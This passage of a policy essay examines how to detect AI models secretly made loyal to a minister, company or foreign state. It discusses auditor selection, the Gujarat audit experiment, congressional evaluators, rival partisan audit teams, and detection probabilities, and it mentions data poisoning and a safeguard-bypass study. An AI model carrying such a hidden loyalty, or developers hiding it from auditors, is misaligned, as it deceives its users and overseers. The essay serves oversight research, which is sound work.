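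The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is also voluntary. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. They also agreed to form internal safety teams. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

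The December deadline for hiring auditors doesn't determine what they may see, and it falls a month before the minimum standards are due. A company could meet it by commissioning a level 1 audit of its public chatbot, from which the minister's civil servants would learn almost nothing about their own assistant. Companies will also hire their own auditors, so leaders with a loyalty to hide could look for one who asks few questions.

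## Who should choose the auditors, and would rival teams help?

An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to keep the client happy. This is a problem wherever companies choose and pay their own auditors, but it is worse in a search for secret loyalties, because the client may have planted the loyalty.

Brundage and colleagues warn that AI audits could turn into rubber-stamping, as they say financial audits did before the 2008 crisis, and that auditors may be biased without realizing it. Philanthropists and AI companies currently pay for most outside testing. Charitable funding doesn't remove the pressure to be lenient, since an evaluator who takes no money from a company still needs its permission to see the next model.

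Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, and a levy on the whole industry. They don't recommend any of these yet, because there is little evidence about which would work. A levy could be small, since one percent of the cost of the $105 million pretraining run in the earlier example would roughly pay for a level 2 audit. Insurers have a strong incentive to measure risks accurately, because they lose money when they underestimate one. But they lose it only when somebody files a claim, which won't happen if a loyalty stays hidden.

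### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on changing how auditors get their work comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit, with measurements in three seasons. The plants in the experiment hired private firms to do these audits. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile factory. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

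The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system with four parts.

1. A lottery assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to use.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

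| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that were just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck readings for airborne particles that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution at plants assigned to them by lottery than at plants that had hired them. So the new system changed how firms behaved rather than just attracting more honest ones. The plants responded by cutting emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

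Duflo and colleagues could test the four parts only as a package, and they think each part depends on the others. Without backchecks, a plant could cancel out the higher fee with a side payment, and without the lottery, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison wasn't randomized.

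An AI regulator could easily copy the lottery, the flat fee and the central fund. Backchecks are harder to copy, because an engineer can remeasure a chimney ten days later, but nobody has an instrument that detects a secret loyalty. The nearest substitute is probably a set of test models like the one in Anthropic's auditing game. The regulator could mix models that researchers had deliberately made loyal with untouched ones, and pay auditors partly by how well they told them apart. An auditor who never found anything would lose money. This would test only how well auditors find loyalties like the planted ones, and a real culprit might hide one better.

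Somebody also has to run the lottery. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, with the government approving its standards. Such a body could also assign auditors, which would take the choice away from the company but give the government more influence over audits. That is a problem if the suspect is a minister.

### An evaluator that answers to Congress

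Dillingham and colleagues argue that every US institution now in a position to evaluate leading models belongs to the executive branch. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency have good reason to look for a model that favors its developer or a foreign state, but no such reason to look for one that favors the president or a cabinet secretary.

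The executive branch also has a lot of leverage over AI companies. The Pentagon signed agreements with four of them in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department controls export licenses for chips, and the Justice Department can bring antitrust cases. A company might even slant its model without being asked, hoping to win a contract. Dillingham and Pimpale are fellows at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, another version of the argument, adds that the access a government needs to check a model also gives it a chance to shape the model.

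Their example of such pressure is the Biden administration's effort to get social media platforms to remove posts that officials considered misinformation. A federal appeals court found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it didn't decide whether the pressure was lawful. The case is reasonable evidence that officials pressure technology companies, but not that any official has asked for a loyal model.

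Government evaluators may also withhold their findings. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes an October 2024 exercise in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of leading AI systems. The exercise was part of a program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which now houses CAISI. The institute did not publish the results, reportedly for political reasons, and a finding that a model favored the sitting president would be far more embarrassing.

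Dillingham and colleagues therefore want Congress to create its own technical team, either within an existing congressional agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. FAI suggests the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The team would have legal authority to test the models the government uses, including ordinary commercial ones, and would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* also proposes giving GAO more capacity to audit AI in national security.

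Some companies might welcome such a team. FAI argues that a company under pressure to plant a loyalty could truthfully reply that it can't do so without being detected. That would be an exaggeration with today's methods, given how poorly questioning detected the narrow loyalty in the Qwen models. But an official who faces even a 30% chance of exposure may decide not to ask for a planted loyalty.

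A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make verification mandatory for the most powerful models, with licensed private verifiers reporting to CAISI at least twice a year, according to Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Since CAISI is part of the executive branch, reporting to it wouldn't meet Dillingham and colleagues' objection. However, a state attorney general, whom the president doesn't control, could ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous to release.

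A congressional team would have its own weakness, because it would answer to whoever controls Congress. Forethought notes that legislators have more incentive to oversee the executive when the opposing party holds the presidency. When one party holds both, the people who set the team's budget may not want it to investigate their own president. In a parliamentary system, the government usually has a majority, so a minister's own party could usually decide how thoroughly the minister's AI assistant was audited.

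### Auditors from every faction

Davidson and colleagues want developers to share information with several legislators from every major party. The information would cover what the models can do, who uses them and with how much computing power, how the developer intends them to behave, and what safeguards exist against a coup. Most legislators couldn't check any of this themselves, so Davidson and colleagues also want independent auditors to have enough access to verify it and judge whether any redactions are appropriate.

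A stronger arrangement would let the parties choose auditors as well. Each party in the legislature would name a technical team, and every team would have the same access and could search the assistant for loyalty to the other parties' leaders. If the minister belongs to party A, the teams from parties B and C have a strong reason to test the assistant with the minister's name. Party A's team would look just as hard for favoritism toward the leaders of B and C. Like opposing lawyers in a trial, the teams would not have to be impartial.

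Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this for AI. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* describes a company that works with a bipartisan group of experts to build AI judges that evaluate political answers. But those experts form a single team, so disagreements among them may never become public.

Other proposals have countries check one another. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses mutual verification of hardware and code. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the project's data centers, while decrypting the model's weights would require the consent of two-thirds of those countries. Letting any one worried party halt the work, but requiring broad agreement for a dangerous step, would also suit rival auditors. Forethought's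 proposal is only an analogy, though, because its countries share control of a project and don't send teams to search for hidden loyalties.

Rival teams would still need the Gujarat reforms. If each party paid its own auditors, the richest party would probably hire the best ones, so a central fund should give every team the same budget. The organizers could also publish each team's score on the test models, so that the public would see the poor score of any party that sent campaign staff instead of engineers.

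### Ballots and missiles

Elections and arms control already use rivals as inspectors. After the November 2020 presidential election, officials in the US state of Georgia recounted about five million paper ballots by hand. Pairs of election workers sorted the ballots while monitors from both parties watched. Panels with a member from each party ruled on unclear votes. The recount found several thousand ballots that four counties had missed, and it confirmed the winner. The losing candidate, Donald Trump, continued to claim fraud.

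This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because there was no comparison group of counties that recounted without party monitors. The result may be due mostly to the use of paper ballots. Two people from opposing parties nearly always agree on what vote a ballot records, but they have much more room to argue about whether the summary of an inspection is slightly too gentle.

New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in 2011. Each country declared its long-range missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, and could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Inspectors gave little notice and, at missile bases, picked which missile to examine. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Secure enclaves offer AI auditors a similar compromise. The two countries carried out more than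 300 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Russia later refused to resume them, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

The inspections let each side test the other's declarations, but they were much less suited to finding undeclared weapons. An earlier treaty banned intermediate-range ground-launched missiles and provided for inspections until 2001. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, it relied on intelligence rather than an inspection. Auditors who search only the training data that a developer has declared are likewise poorly suited to finding data it has not declared.

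Arms inspections are also reciprocal. Each country admitted inspectors partly because it wanted to send its own. An AI developer that admitted teams from political parties would get no such access to the parties in return, so a law or a government contract would have to require it to admit them.

### What three teams add

Suppose three teams work independently, and each has a 30% chance of detecting a loyalty. The chance that at least one of them does is

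1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

If each team also has a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest model, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

Whether the extra detections are worth the extra false alarms depends on what counts as a finding. The table uses a 5% prior probability that a model has a hidden loyalty.

| What counts as a finding | Loyal models caught | Honest models accused | Chance that an accused model is loyal |
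|---|---|---|---|
| An objection from a single team working alone | 30% | 5% | 24% |
| An objection from any of three teams | 66% | 14% | 20% |
| Objections from at least two of three teams | 22% | 0.7% | 61% |
| An objection from any of three teams that a second test confirms | 59% | 0.7% | 81% |

Requiring a majority of three teams to agree catches fewer well-hidden loyalties than one team working alone. If each team independently detects a loyalty with probability *p*, a majority detects it with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is higher than *p* only when *p* is above one half. When a loyalty is well hidden, *p* is low.

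The last row assumes that the second test confirms 90% of correct accusations and 5% of false ones. That seems plausible because confirming a loyalty is much easier than finding one. In the earlier example, an auditor who knew which principal to suspect needed 5,000 conversations, including controls, instead of 200,000. An accuser can also supply the activation condition, which makes the test even smaller. Any team should therefore be able to start an investigation, but the finding should depend on evidence that other teams can reproduce.

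The 66% is too high for partisan teams. If the assistant is loyal to party A's minister, A's team may not look for the loyalty, or may keep quiet about it. That leaves two motivated teams, B's and C's, with a combined chance of 51%. Requiring a majority of the three teams to find the loyalty would lower the chance to 9%, because B and C would both have to find it. In a two-party system, only one team is motivated, and the chance falls back to 30%.

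Teams also tend to miss the same things, because they read the same research and use similar tools. Let *b* be the share of loyalties that no team could find. If each team still finds 30% of all loyalties, the chance that at least one of *k* teams succeeds is

(1 − *b*) × [1 − (1 − 0.3/(1 − *b*))^*k*].

| Share of loyalties that no team could find | Three teams | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 97% |
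| 25% | 59% | 75% |
| 50% | 47% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, every team finds the same 30%, so the extra teams add nothing. Using different tools should help. If all three teams used one company's model to read the training data, a loyalty in that model could mislead them all. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that different companies' models are unlikely to share a loyalty, so each team could use a model from a different developer, none of them the auditee.

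If every team is supposed to receive identical material, a developer that gives one team a clean checkpoint and another team a different one risks being caught when the teams compare fingerprints. Rivalry between auditors can also reduce their bias, but it doesn't help if the developer withholds the incriminating files from every team, because then they all fail together. If the developer did so in half of all cases, and no team could succeed without the files, the 66% would fall to 33%.

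Identical access should also give each team the same right to draw its own sample. In the earlier example of a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, a random sample of a million had a 22% chance of including at least one poisoned document. Three teams sharing one sample still have a 22% chance. If each team draws its own sample of a million, the chance that at least one team receives a poisoned document rises to 53%.

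### Accusations, leaks and silence

A party can gain from accusing its rivals of controlling an AI whether or not the accusation is true, especially just before an election. If each of three teams made a baseless accusation in one audit out of five, 49% of honest models would face at least one. The second test would expose most of these accusations if the accuser had to hand over the prompts, the control names and the results of every run. Teams should also register their main tests in advance, because someone who compares the minister with a colleague on 100 measures can expect about five "significant" differences by chance.

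Even so, voters may remember a false accusation and miss the correction. The teams could agree to keep an accusation confidential for two weeks while the other teams repeat the test. The accused party's team must not be able to extend that period, or it could delay a true finding until after the election.

More teams also mean more people who could leak the developer's secrets. If each person has a 2% chance of leaking something during an audit, a team of five has a 10% chance of at least one leak, and three such teams have a 26% chance. Secure enclaves can reduce how much they could leak. But the design in *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* assumes that neither side wants to be caught cheating, and a party that expects to lose power anyway may care less about being caught.

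A team might also find a loyalty and say nothing. Party B could save the evidence for the last week of a campaign or use it to blackmail the minister. It could even learn to activate the loyalty itself and do so when that would embarrass the minister. To discourage this, the hardware could record every team's queries and results and release them to all the teams after a fixed delay. Party C could then see that B had known. The delay has to be short, because a delay of a year, for example, would still give a team time to choose when to use what it found.

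Some principals have friends in every party. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, consisting of senior officials in hostile states, senior officials in the US and allied governments, and the leaders of AI companies. Rival parties would probably investigate domestic politicians well, and all of them would want to expose a loyalty to a hostile state. They might be less eager to investigate a company leader who donates to every party, or an intelligence agency that they all support. Adding technical insiders at AI companies brings the list to between 500 and 2,000 people, and no party has a particular reason to suspect most of them.

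One remedy is to add a team drawn by lottery from accredited auditors, so that no party chooses it. The team could test all 25 high-priority principals under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination and 25,000 in total.

The lottery team could also help groups with no faction in the legislature. A small party or an ethnic minority might suspect that the assistant works against it on somebody's behalf, while the large parties see no advantage in finding out. Such groups should be able to submit names and situations for testing. Testing one more principal takes few conversations, so an auditor could accept many requests.

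Rival teams help least in countries without real political opposition. A ruling party there could appoint every team, or let a tame opposition party appoint some of them, and none would dare to report that a model was secretly loyal to the country's leader. The chance of detection would be close to zero however many teams took part, yet the government could still advertise a multiparty audit. Foreign auditors would be more independent, but the government could refuse them entry, and they could then test only models with public weights and services that accept foreign customers.
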